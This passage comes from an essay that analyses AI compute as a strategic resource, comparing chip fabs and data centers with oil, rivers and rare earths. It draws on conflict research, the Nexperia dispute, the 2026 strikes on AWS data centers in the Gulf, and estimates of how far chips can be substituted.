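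If international cables were cut, a captor couldn't sell computing time to customers abroad, but it could still train a model using data brought in on disks. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes how damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Yemen's Houthi movement denied accusations that it had cut the cables. Ships' anchors can also damage cables by accident, so an attacker may be hard to identify.

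Data centers thus most resemble onshore oil in Le Billon's table. An outsider can steal some of what they hold but can more easily threaten to shut them down.

### The seizure of Nexperia

A government can also take control of a chip company without sending troops. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which let it block or reverse the company's decisions, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all the shares under a trustee's control, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer direct it.

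The Dutch side then controlled the headquarters and the European fabs, but about 70 percent of the chips made in Europe went to Dongguan in southern China for packaging and testing. China blocked exports from that plant in early October. Later that month, Nexperia's European management stopped sending the plant wafers, saying it had not paid for them. Honda cut production in North America for lack of chips, although each missing part cost very little.

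China soon allowed exports for civilian use to resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. But the company remained split. The Chinese unit refused to follow instructions from the Netherlands and looked for Chinese wafers, while the European side looked for packaging elsewhere. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended.

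If the Dutch government mainly wanted to keep the European fabs out of Wingtech's control, it succeeded. But it didn't gain control of a working supply chain, because most of the packaging took place abroad, outside its authority. An invader who took TSMC's fabs would depend on more suppliers than Nexperia did, and on machines that are much harder to replace. However, the Nexperia dispute lasted only weeks before both governments eased their restrictions, so it is weak evidence of what either side could have built for itself in a few years.

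### Evidence that captured hardware can run

Other cases of seized machinery suggest that its usefulness depends on whether the new holder has the parts, skilled staff and power to run it. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept more than 400 aircraft that its airlines had leased from foreign companies. Sanctions cut off official parts and maintenance, but the airlines kept many of the planes flying with parts that were smuggled in or taken from grounded aircraft. They already had pilots and mechanics who knew the planes. Russia had less success with Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops captured in March 2022. All six reactors had stopped generating by that September, and none had resumed regular production by the end of 2025. Many of the staff had left, and fighting repeatedly cut the plant's power lines.

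Seized AI chips, like the aircraft, would probably be usable, because a country with its own data centers already has people who can operate and repair them. A seized fab would probably be harder to use, because its output, like the power plant's, depends on its staff and on connections that an occupier may not control.

The best evidence on whether a captor could use a data center would come from a site whose operator left without cooperating. Turning the machines on would prove little, but if the new operator had most of the chips working together six months later without the manufacturer's help, a captor could probably do the same.

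Yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, is the most informative measure of whether a fab can operate without foreign support. It would have to stay stable for a year or more after that support ended, because a fab could run for a while on stored chemicals and spare parts. Such evidence is most likely to come from China's leading chipmakers, if further export controls cut them off entirely from foreign service. A stable yield there would remove one obstacle to using a captured fab, but an invader would still have to persuade or force the engineers to work.

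## Territorial fixity

Smugglers have moved thousands of AI chips across borders, but an invader who wants a fab's output has to occupy and hold the land it stands on. High territorial fixity therefore turns a dispute over a resource into a dispute over land. Governments can split money or trade in any proportion, but land is harder to divide, and people often care about it for reasons unrelated to its economic value.

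### Claims to land, sea and rivers

The Issue Correlates of War project records official claims by one state to another's territory, and official complaints about the use of a river or a stretch of sea, whether or not anyone threatened force. Researchers can therefore use its data to test whether governments use force more often over land than over rivers or sea. In *Bones of Contention*, Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues compared territorial, river and maritime claims. They counted a militarized attempt when a state threatened, displayed or used force to change the situation, and a peaceful attempt when the two sides negotiated or turned to a mediator or court.

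The table counts each pair of states separately. The last two columns show the number of attempts per year of data for each kind of claim.

| Subject of the claim | Claims | Militarized attempts | Militarized attempts per 100 claims | Militarized attempts per 100 years of claims | Peaceful attempts per 100 years of claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | 191 | 205 | 107 | 3.4 | 17 |
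| Maritime zones | 143 | 94 | 66 | 3.0 | 16 |
| Rivers | 82 | 19 | 23 | 2.5 | 25 |

Well under half of the claims led to any militarized attempts, though some led to several. Territorial claims led to almost five times as many attempts per claim as river claims, but only about a third more for each year a claim lasted. The two ratios differ because territorial claims lasted longer. The data cover about 32 years for the average territorial claim and 9 for the average river claim, so a dispute over land has far more time to turn violent.

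The comparison is imperfect because the territorial data begin in 1816 and the rest in 1900, and only the river data include the Middle East. The differences between the three kinds of claim disappeared once Hensel and colleagues controlled for recent disputes between the same two states. The value of the specific place or river mattered more than the kind of claim. On a twelve-point scale of importance, the yearly risk of a militarized dispute rose from about 1 percent at the bottom to about 5 percent at the top, regardless of kind.

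Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay later identified 843 territorial claims worldwide in *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*. Depending on the era, between 33 and 46 percent became militarized. Deaths occurred in 33 percent of the claims that began between 1900 and 1945, but in only 13 percent of those that began after the Cold War. The second figure is based on six deadly claims out of 45, and some of the others may have turned deadly after the data end in 2001. Slightly under half of all the claimed territories had valuable natural resources, and that share has fallen since the Second World War.

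### Oil near a border

If states fight to seize oil, they should fight more often where the oil is easy to reach. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner tested this in *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (2013), using 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea. They measured how far each country's nearest oil or gas field was from its neighbor, and whether the two used force against each other in each year from 1946 to 2001. They counted blockades, border clashes and attacks as force, as well as full wars.

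In their theory, a war moves the border by an unpredictable distance, and any oil field the border passes changes hands. A country with oil near the border is more cautious because it could lose the oil, while its neighbor is more aggressive because it could gain it. The neighbor's aggression usually outweighs the owner's caution, so the risk of conflict rises.

The data broadly fit. For pairs without oil, the risk of conflict was 3.1 percent a year. When one country had oil right at the border, it was 11.6 percent. Their estimates imply this formula for oil *d* kilometers from the border:

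yearly risk in percent ≈ 11.6 − 9.1 × (1 − e^(−d/100))

The risk was 5.8 percent when the oil was 100 kilometers from the border and about 3 percent at 300 kilometers, roughly the same as with no oil. Pairs in which both countries had oil at equal, moderate distances had a risk of 4.1 percent, perhaps because each had something to lose. The risk of full war was much lower, but it also rose, from an average of 0.4 percent a year to 2.6 percent when only one country had oil and it was at the border.

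Offshore oil near a neighbor's coast had much the same effect as onshore oil near its border. Le Billon sees offshore platforms as protected from rebels, but a navy can reach them, so that protection doesn't extend to conflicts between states.

Caselli and colleagues' evidence is weakest on causation, because they compared each country's relations with its different neighbors, and those relations may differ for reasons other than oil. The results held when they used only oil discovered after the border was set. But when they compared each pair of countries with itself over time, most of the effects were no longer statistically significant. There were too few discoveries and border changes for a firm test.

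Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, used much better data on discoveries, from more than 600,000 exploratory wells, to compare conflict before and after companies struck oil or gas. Discoveries increased conflict between states only in areas that more than one state could plausibly claim. According to *Oil Sparks Conflict Only Where Territorial Claims Overlap*, a summary on the PoliSciData website, Kikuta mapped these areas using three postwar norms: respect for existing borders, protection of minorities, and states' rights over nearby seas.

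Kikuta's result suggests that a fixed and valuable resource causes trouble between states mainly where they already have grounds to dispute the land. Compute in Taiwan, which China claims, would therefore be more likely to cause trouble than compute in Arizona or Abu Dhabi, which no other state claims.

### Water moves, but the upstream position doesn't

The advantage of being upstream on a river is tied to territory, even though the water crosses borders. Turkey can dam the Euphrates before it reaches Syria and Iraq, and neither can gain the same position without taking Turkish territory. The three countries can still bargain over the water, because they can divide it by volume or season without moving a border.

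The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, in *Environment, Scarcity, and Violence* (1999), argued that upstream and downstream neighbors are likely to fight over a river only under four conditions. The downstream country must depend heavily on the water, the upstream country must be threatening to cut the flow substantially, and the two must have a history of hostility. The downstream country must also believe it is militarily stronger, which Homer-Dixon considered the most important condition. A stronger upstream country has little to fear from its neighbor.

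Homer-Dixon thought the Nile came closest to meeting all four conditions. Egypt gets nearly all its fresh water from the river and has a much stronger air force than Ethiopia, which began building a huge dam on the Blue Nile in 2011. Egyptian politicians threatened force at times, but Ethiopia opened the dam in September 2025 without being attacked. Bombing the dam once its reservoir was full would have flooded Sudan. The four conditions may therefore be necessary for a river war but not sufficient.

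The wider record is more peaceful still. Aaron Wolf, Shira Yoffe and Mark Giordano, in *International Waters* (2003), catalogued 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999, and classed 1,228 as cooperative and 507 as hostile. Violence occurred in only 37 disputes, 30 of them between Israel and a neighbor, while states signed 157 water treaties. Most of the dealings, both cooperative and hostile, consisted only of words, so the count is better evidence that states rarely fight over water than that they share it well. Owsiak and Mitchell, in *Conflict Management in Land, River, and Maritime Claims*, found that states often bring a third party into river disputes but don't let it impose a decision.

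The Indus Waters Treaty was long the standard example of such cooperation. The World Bank brokered the treaty in 1960. It gave India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and gave Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones, which also flow through Indian-held territory. India could build hydroelectric dams on the western rivers but store only limited amounts of water. The treaty survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999.

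On April 23, 2025, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a day after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. The two countries fought for four days in May over the killings, not the rivers, and the ceasefire left the treaty suspended. That summer, an arbitration court in The Hague ruled that it still had authority over the treaty and that India must let the western rivers flow. India rejected the rulings. In December 2025, India was speeding up dam projects on the Chenab, one of the western rivers, and Pakistan accused it of abruptly changing the river's flow.

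India can't yet do much more than change the timing. The treaty allowed it to store 3.6 million acre-feet on the western rivers, which carry about 135 million a year:

3.6 ÷ 135 × 365 ≈ 10 days of average flow

India hadn't built even that much storage. Holding water back for a few days in the planting season can still damage crops, and a sudden release can cause floods, but cutting Pakistan off would take large new dams and many years. Pakistan meets Homer-Dixon's conditions of dependence on the water and a long history of hostility with its upstream neighbor, but it is the weaker power in a conventional war. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, Pakistan's threat is harder to dismiss than it would be on conventional strength alone.

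A country that imports AI chips or rents computing time abroad resembles a downstream state because a foreign government can stop the supply. But India is permanently upstream of Pakistan because of geography, whereas companies and their suppliers built the American and Taiwanese positions in compute within a few decades.

### Which parts of compute can move

The table places the parts of the compute supply chain beside the natural resources.

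| Resource | What can leave | What stays behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crude oil | Oil, once pumped | The field |
| River water | The water | The upstream position and the dams |
| Minerals | Ore and stones, once dug | The deposit |
| AI chips | The chips | Nothing |
| Fabs | Staff and, with difficulty, machines | Buildings, utilities and nearby suppliers |
| Data centers | Data, software and users' work | Buildings, power supply and cooling |

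Finished chips are the least fixed item in the table, and fabs are nearly as fixed as an oil field. A conqueror could in principle dismantle a fab and ship it home, as the Soviet Union did with German factories after 1945. But ASML ships a single extreme ultraviolet machine in about 40 freight containers and sends its own engineers to assemble it, so the relocated machines would be of little use without ASML's help.

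Unlike an oil field, a fab can be built elsewhere, given enough time and money. TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It expects to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center.

A data center is as immobile as a chip fab, but most of what its customers value can be sent over a cable. Iranian strikes in the Gulf in 2026 tested how much of it gets out when a data center is attacked.

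### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. Customers can keep copies of their work in two zones so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't stop them. The UAE region had three zones.

On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, objects struck a data center in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the backup generators, and AWS predicted that restoring connections would take several hours, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS later confirmed direct hits on two UAE facilities and damage from a drone that struck near a third site, in Bahrain, according to The National's *Drone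 strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

Customers lost access to rented servers, file storage and databases, and sometimes to the control panel they would have used to move their work. Snowflake, a data storage and analytics company, warned that its users in the region might be unable to sign in. Several large Emirati banks, including First Abu Dhabi Bank and Emirates NBD, had trouble with their apps or phone banking at the same time. The National couldn't establish whether the strikes were the cause, but Reuters later reported, citing an unnamed source, that the AWS failures had affected some banking.

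AWS urged customers to move to other parts of the world immediately. Most of those in Bahrain left before April, when damage to a second zone made the whole Bahrain region unavailable, according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). In the UAE, most customers restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy, according to AWS's notice on the monitoring site StatusGator. By early September, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) reported that MongoDB databases still in Bahrain no longer ran and that nobody could move or restore them.

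The expected repair time grew from hours to a day, and by the end of April to several months. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers in both countries lost data permanently.

The sites stayed down mainly because AWS had designed its backups to survive the loss of one zone, and the attacks damaged several. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Bahrain was later attacked again and that cruise missiles hit the data center there. Iranian state media claimed it was destroyed. In the UAE, AWS was still replacing equipment and trying to recover the other two zones. It gave no date for reopening either region and said it would next report on Bahrain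 in early 2027.

The attacks also cast doubt on the UAE's plans to become a center for AI. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to take about one gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt data center complex there, but by September 2026 it hadn't signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal. The delay may have other causes as well, since OpenAI had gone nearly ten months without signing before the first strike. The UAE was considering putting data centers underground, which would protect them from drones but make them more expensive to build and cool.

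Most customers, then, moved their work out of these data centers. An army that had captured the buildings instead of bombing them would have found most of the business gone. The strikes did lasting damage to the sites, but they denied service only temporarily to customers with copies abroad. Some of the other customers may have had little choice because of rules on where they could keep their data. AWS's notice on the monitoring site Sentivel advised customers to choose a new region with their "data residency requirements" in mind. Such rules are common for banks and government agencies, and they keep work in a country that it could otherwise leave.

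AI work may be harder to move than banking. These were general cloud sites, and a bank's systems can run on ordinary servers that AWS has in dozens of other places. A company that lost a site with 100,000 AI chips could copy its model weights abroad within minutes, but it would still need a similar number of idle chips there, and few operators have that many while demand exceeds supply.

### How fast the fabs are leaving Taiwan

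Moving chip production to another country takes longer than moving banking operations. By late 2026, TSMC's Arizona site had one fab in volume production. It makes chips on a 4-nanometer process, including the processors for Nvidia's Blackwell (the number labels the process generation, and smaller means newer). TSMC plans to start 3-nanometer production in a second Arizona fab in 2027 and 2-nanometer production in a third around the end of the decade. In Taiwan, it began making 2-nanometer chips in volume in late 2025. Nvidia designed Rubin, Blackwell's successor, for a 3-nanometer process, so the Arizona site can't make it until the second fab opens.

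TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in Arizona once it finishes the site there, which would still leave most of it in Taiwan. In January 2026, when Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of investment in the United States under a trade deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the goal was to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

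Suppose Taiwan makes nine-tenths of the world's leading chips. Capacity elsewhere is then one-ninth of Taiwan's. For the island's share to fall to a third, capacity elsewhere would have to reach twice Taiwan's, so the ratio between the two must rise 18-fold. Over *n* years, the ratio has to grow each year by a factor of:

18^(1/n)

Capacity outside Taiwan would have to grow by about 34 percent a year for ten years, even if TSMC built nothing more in Taiwan. If capacity in Taiwan grew by 10 percent a year, capacity elsewhere would have to grow by about 47 percent a year.

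In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group projected that Taiwan's share of capacity for processors below 10 nanometers would fall from 69 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2032. At that pace, the ratio of capacity elsewhere to capacity in Taiwan would grow about 10 percent a year.

| Taiwan's share falls from nine-tenths to | Growth in the ratio needed to get there in 5 years | In 10 years | Time needed at the forecast pace |
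| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-half | 55 percent a year | 25 percent a year | 24 years |
| One-third | 78 percent a year | 34 percent a year | 31 years |

The forecast predates TSMC's larger Arizona plan and includes older chips, so the pace for AI chips could be faster. Even at three times the forecast pace, Taiwan would make more than half of the leading chips in the early 2030s. The new fabs would also have to work without Taiwan's packaging plants and engineers.

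It is disputed whether relocating the fabs would make a war over Taiwan less likely. Relocation would reduce what China could gain by seizing them and what it could deny other countries by destroying them. But many Taiwanese regard the fabs as a "silicon shield", a phrase from a 2001 book by the journalist Craig Addison, because they give the United States a strong reason to defend the island and China a reason not to damage its own chip supply. Moving the fabs would weaken both reasons. It would not end China's claim to Taiwan, which the Communist government has made since 1949, long before TSMC was founded in 1987.

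## Substitutability

A country that can't capture Taiwan's fabs can try to do without them, by using other chips, writing more efficient software or hiring more researchers. The better these substitutes work, the less it gains by fighting. A lack of substitutes is half of what Ding and Dafoe mean by strategic dependency. Economists measure substitutability with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one percent. Demand is inelastic if the elasticity is below 1, which means buyers cut back so little that they spend more in total when the price rises, and elastic if it is above 1, which means they spend less.

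### Why scarcity can make a resource worth fighting for

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) presents a mathematical model in which this elasticity largely determines whether two countries fight. Country S owns a fixed stock of a nonrenewable resource, such as oil, and sells it to country A, which has none. In each period, A decides how much to spend on weapons and whether to invade. If A invades, it captures a share of the remaining stock and destroys the rest. Its share is larger if it spends more on weapons.

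When the elasticity ε is constant, the price and the total value (price times quantity) depend on the quantity Q as follows:

price ∝ Q^(−1/ε)

total value ∝ Q^(1 − 1/ε)

The table shows what happens when the supply halves.

| Elasticity | Price is multiplied by | Total value is multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, halving the number of barrels quadruples the price per barrel, so the remaining oil is worth twice as much as the original supply, whereas at an elasticity of 2 it is worth less than the original supply.

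In the simplest version of the model, victory gives A the whole stock. A gains the money it would have paid S for the resource, now and in every later period, minus the cost of the weapons. If demand is inelastic, those payments grow without limit as the stock runs down, so A eventually prefers war however much the weapons cost. If demand is elastic, the payments shrink toward zero, and once A prefers peace, it continues to prefer peace in every later period.

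When fighting destroys part of the stock, inelastic demand leads to war only if A can capture more than a certain share of the stock. Otherwise, peace lasts. With elastic demand, war breaks out only if the initial stock is large enough.

Private companies can make the war start sooner. If the companies in S expect an invasion, they extract the resource quickly, before they lose it. That leaves less in the ground, which gives A a reason to invade earlier. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If nothing limits the speed of extraction, it leads to war in the first period.

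The government of S can sometimes prevent this by taking over sales, extracting more slowly and offering A good terms. But S can't commit to good terms later, so A keeps arming to secure them. S indirectly pays for A's weapons through the better terms, and if the weapons become too expensive, S may prefer a war that private companies would have avoided. Competition among buyers makes this worse. In one example with N resource-poor countries, each country's spending on weapons is proportional to (N − 1)/N, so it is a third higher with three countries than with two if the stock per country is the same.

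The main historical example is the War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884 over deposits of nitrates and guano, used for fertilizer and explosives. British farmers, important customers, had been reluctant to switch to other fertilizers when prices rose. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the revenue and in 1872 to regulate the industry together, but the arrangement failed. After Chile won, nitrates brought in up to 48 percent of its government's revenue.

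The case only partly fits the theory. The deposits became valuable because farmers and explosives makers found uses for them, whereas in the model the value rises because the stock runs out. The elasticity also changed later, when synthetic nitrogen, which had kept Germany supplied during the First World War, took most of Chile's market. As a result, the deposits Chile had conquered lost much of their value within about fifty years.

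### Oil, water and rare earths

Demand for oil is inelastic mainly because most vehicles can't run on anything else. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates of its price elasticity between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run. At 0.1, losing 5 percent of the supply would raise the price by 67 percent and total spending by 59 percent. Over several years, drivers can switch to smaller or electric cars, but air forces have no comparable alternative to jet fuel. The International Energy Agency estimated that electric vehicles displaced about 1.3 million barrels of oil a day in 2024, a little over 1 percent of world consumption.

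An embargo gives a country a stronger motive for war than the model allows for. In the model, S never refuses to sell, so victory only saves A the price of the resource. A country under embargo would gain the whole benefit of having the resource by winning, and that benefit is very large if nothing can replace it. Japan got most of its oil from the United States before the embargo of 1941, and its synthetic fuel program had fallen far short of its targets. Soon after the embargo, Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies, largely for their oil.

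Nothing can replace drinking water, but a person drinks only two or three liters a day. Farms account for about 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide, and farmers can install drip irrigation or grow crops that need less water. A country can also import food. Growing a tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 cubic meters of water, so importing it frees that much water at home.

Desalination limits how much a coastal country has to pay for water. Israel gets most of its household water from the sea, at around 50 cents a cubic meter from its large plants. Drinking water is cheap at that price, so a rich coastal country has little reason to fight over it. A poor or landlocked country has fewer choices. At the same price, the water for a tonne of wheat would cost about $500, roughly twice what the wheat sells for, so a country whose farmers depend on a river could still suffer badly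 if its neighbor cut the flow.

Rare earths show that a cheap input can be almost irreplaceable in the short run. On April 4, 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. China makes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into car motors, missiles and many other products. In May it exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan. In Europe, the price of dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures, roughly tripled within a month.

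The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, hardly enough to justify a war. A cutoff was a threat because manufacturers needed them to finish cars and weapons worth far more. Washington used similar leverage, restricting sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifting the restrictions in July after China agreed to speed up licenses. China announced broader controls in October, then suspended them for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Each government needed something the other could withhold, which made a bargain more likely.

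Buyers also find more substitutes over time. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, prices rose several-fold and then collapsed. Eugene Gholz, in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), attributes much of the collapse to new mines outside China and to users who managed with less, including oil refiners who cut the rare earths in their catalysts. Carmakers can build electric motors without rare-earth magnets, but redesigning a car takes years.

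### Replacing American chips

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the American export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of shipments was 34 percent, Huawei's 28, Alibaba's 7 and Baidu's 4, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in HeadTopics' *화웨이 딥시크 주도로 중국, 엔비디아 대체 기술 개발 가속화*. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu has since claimed that the company's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no figures and that nobody has verified the claim.

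Export controls only partly explain why China is turning to domestic chips. By the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China, Beijing had already begun encouraging companies to use domestic ones. A government that has been cut off once may well pay more for worse chips if nobody abroad can withhold them.

Shares of shipments overstate how far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's, because a Huawei chip does less work than an Nvidia one. Huawei's Ascend 960 should reach the market in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It should perform two quadrillion calculations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*. Nvidia's H100 reached about the same speed in 2022, and its later B200 is more than twice as fast. However,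 the Ascend 960 has over three times as much memory as the H100.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 system. The extra chips need more electricity, cooling and communication between them, so Chinese companies are partly substituting power and engineering for better chips.

They can only do this to a point, because Huawei can't make enough chips. Xu said the company had no plans for large-scale exports because demand in China exceeded what it could supply. According to Lupa.cz, the high-bandwidth memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is one or two generations behind the best. Huawei's chips can replace some of Nvidia's, but Chinese fabs still lack ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and China has no replacement for them yet.

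Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, but the American rule of November 2026 restricts this. The rule covers data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies and those that train models for them, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten. It also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

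The effect of US chip curbs depends on what a company uses its chips for. According to HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, said that companies training large models were under acute pressure, while the founder of an education company said that application developers had hardly noticed. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next leading models on Huawei chips. If those models come close to the best American ones, that would be better evidence that Huawei's chips can replace American chips than any market share figure.

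Export controls thus make compute scarcer in China at first but give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. Acemoglu and colleagues say their model could include a switch to another technology, such as from oil to nuclear power. They don't work out the results, beyond noting that a possible switch would affect incentives in every period, including those before it happens. A Chinese government that expected good domestic chips by 2030 would have less reason to fight for Taiwanese ones in 2027. It would have less reason to wait if it expected its chips to fall further behind.

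### Replacing chips with better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a country with one-seventh of America's compute, roughly China's position on Epoch AI's figures, could match a fixed American result after about 23 months:

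log₂(72 ÷ 10) × 8 ≈ 23 months

This assumes each country puts all its compute into a single model. The more serious limitation is that the United States would improve its algorithms too. If both countries use the same improved algorithms, China can do more than before, but the ratio of their effective compute doesn't change. Efficiency gains make up for a lack of chips when a country needs a certain capability, such as a model that can run a power grid, but they don't help it overtake a rival unless it keeps them secret.

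Better algorithms may partly complement chips, and so favor whoever has more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the efficiency gains that others had estimated. Most of the gains they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

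The prices customers pay give some support to IAPS's reply that companies use efficiency gains to build bigger models and serve more users. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy the use of AI models by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word. The price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. Even at the 90th percentile of usage, though, the models were well below the most capable ones available.

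Whether efficiency gains raise the total demand for chips depends on the elasticity again. Suppose an improvement doubles the work each chip does and companies pass the whole saving on to customers. The number of chips they need then changes by a factor of:

2^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 0.5, they need 0.71 times as many chips, and with an elasticity of 2, they need twice as many. This makes IAPS's reply hard to combine with the comparison to oil. If cheaper AI alone increases use enough to raise total demand for chips, then demand is elastic, and in the resource-war model the total value of a resource with elastic demand falls as it becomes scarcer. IAPS's reply and the oil comparison can both be true only if other causes, such as new uses for AI, explain much of the growth in demand.

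### Replacing compute with researchers

A company short of chips for its research might manage with more or better researchers, who could design careful small experiments instead of running many large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers could substitute for chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

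They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, which describes how a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes:

ln(research compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between two inputs is above 1, companies readily replace one with the other. If it is close to 0, they need both in fixed proportions, as a truck needs a driver. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 between compute and researchers, which means that when researchers' wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of compute, companies use about 28 percent more compute per researcher.

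Another version of their calculation gave the opposite answer. It counts the experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model, rather than raw compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

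The data are too weak to choose between the two results. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it always equaled a third of training compute, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed, the second result could be badly wrong, since the assumption fixes the number of large experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model of AI research but describes it as a possible strong complement to labor.

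The difference between a σ of 2.58 and a σ of 0 matters a great deal for conflict. At 2.58, China could respond to export controls by moving more of its many engineers into AI research, and a rival that bombed its data centers would delay that research less than expected. At 0, extra engineers could not make up for lost chips, and the research would stall. A σ below 1 would also make the sudden jump to superintelligence that Hendrycks and Khoja fear much less likely, because AI systems doing research would soon have to wait for experiments.

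However well human labor substitutes for compute today, automating research would make it a weaker substitute. AI systems need AI chips to do research, while human researchers can work without them, at least for a while. The more research AI systems do, the less a country short of compute gains from having many human experts.

### Demand for AI is probably inelastic in the short run

The best available measurements of price elasticity are for the use of AI models. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open model at different prices. When they ignored differences between models, they estimated an elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models tend to cost more and still sell well. Comparing sellers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity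 raised it to 1.11. The margin of error on the last estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below 1.

Even if the 1.11 estimate were exact, it would overstate the elasticity for AI as a whole. A customer who finds one seller too expensive can buy the same model from another, but if every seller raises its price, the customer must pay more or use less AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller. Lisk (2026), who also used OpenRouter data, got averages of 0.78 or 1.10 depending on the assumed size of the market, and these also include switching between products.

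Demand for chips should be even less elastic than demand for AI, because chips are only part of the cost of AI. If chips make up 60 percent of that cost, a 10 percent rise in their price raises the cost of using AI by 6 percent. If the elasticity for AI use is 0.8, customers then use 4.8 percent less, so the elasticity for chips is only about 0.48. A buyer who can switch to another kind of chip will respond more strongly.

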